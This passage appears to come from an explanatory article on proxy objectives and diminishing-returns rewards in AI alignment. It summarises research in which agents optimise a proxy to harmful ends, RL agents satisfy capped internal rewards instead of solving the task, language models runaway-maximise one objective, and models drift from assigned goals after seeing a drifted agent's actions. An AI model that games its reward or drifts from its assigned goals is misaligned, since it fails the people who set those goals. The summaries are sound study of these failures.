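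He proposes a simpler condition under which a robot that optimises the proxy to the end must leave people worse off. The condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state in which it falls to its minimum is worse than the present. This does not require diminishing returns, only that the missing attribute matters enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider remedies. The robot could leave the missing attributes unchanged, or the person could keep updating the proxy. Combining the two leads to the best achievable state if the proxy always covers the attributes that currently offer the most and the least utility per unit of resources. Diminishing returns do help here, because the proof assumes that true utility is concave, so a series of local improvements cannot get stuck short of the best state. Neth replies that people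 would have to measure every attribute, and they use proxies because they can't. He prefers stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse, though he admits that this can be hard to notice.

Other small errors can matter just as much. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy slightly rewards a useful intermediate step, and the best policy under that proxy stays at that step instead of going on to the goal. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy was specified with an astronomical amount of information. The paper also shows that a sufficiently limited agent can use a modest proxy to improve on the present. An assumption about curvature supplies only a little of the information that a capable agent's proxy would need.

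### Agents trained with curved rewards

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested agents that apply a curve to each objective before adding the results. Their most successful method used a logarithm on one side of zero and an exponential on the other. One such curve is $\log(1+x)$ for gains and $1-e^{-x}$ for losses. A gain of 3 on one objective then adds about 1.4, while a loss of 3 on another subtracts about 19, so the agent avoids sacrificing one objective for another. Unlike the value function in prospect theory, this curve is concave for losses as well as gains.

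The method learned faster than a leading alternative on three of four tasks and reached the same final performance. The alternative already set a threshold for one of the objectives, so the tests did not compare curved rewards with a plain sum. Because the designers chose the curves themselves, the results show how agents behave with such rewards but not whether the curves match anyone's preferences.

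A reward that levels off does not guarantee good behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents rewarded for relieving their own simulated needs. The total reward they could get this way was provably capped. Still, in both tasks tested, agents trained with PPO relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more reward at every setting checked. They did worse than agents with no such reward. A modest penalty for resetting the need restored good performance.

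### Language models told about diminishing returns

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep several goals in balance when the instructions and rewards call for it. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps per test. In one test, the model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two objectives. The instructions explained that each objective had diminishing returns.

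In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first objective on every step. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154, where an even division would have given 615 of each. With logarithmic rewards, another unit of the neglected objective would by then have been worth about seven times as much as one of the favoured objective. The run still earned about three-quarters of the possible increase in reward, because most of a logarithmic reward comes from the first units.

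Pihlakas and Kuriakose repeated the test with a hint that balancing the totals was beneficial. The hint improved performance but did not eliminate the failures. In one run, GPT-4o mini began with an even split, put everything into the second objective from step 6, and ended with totals of 125 and 1,105. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with 659 and 571, an imbalance that barely reduces the reward.

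They also tested goods that, like room temperature, have an ideal amount. When there was one such good, both models mostly kept it near its target. When there were two, the models often let one rise far above its target of 100, although the rewards penalised any large excess. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both goods close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let the second climb to more than 220 above its target. In its most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of the second good, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 above the target. In the published steps of that run, it kept the first good within about 10 of its target.

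Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta selected the runs published in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* to illustrate failures, and the paper gives no overall failure rate. They say they avoided averages because the average looks balanced if some runs maximise the first objective and others the second. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have counted the runs that failed.

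It is also unclear why the models failed. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that developers train language models on sums of separate scores, so a high score on one goal can make up for neglecting another. They suggest that applying a concave curve to each score before adding them would teach models to balance their goals. The experiments do not test this, because they involved no training. The models also had information about the diminishing returns and usually acted on it at first, so the failures do not show that they had learned the wrong utility function.

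The researchers' other main hypothesis, put forward in a later version of *BioBlue*, is that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. This would explain the long runs of identical answers, and perhaps the steady increases of five units at a time. The paper leaves open why the failures occur only when there are several objectives. If the hypothesis is right, a better utility function would not be enough to fix the problem.

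Newer models may do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models generally resisted drifting from an assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task, but many still drifted when their context contained the actions of an agent that had already drifted. The effect varied widely between model families, and the study did not test diminishing returns.
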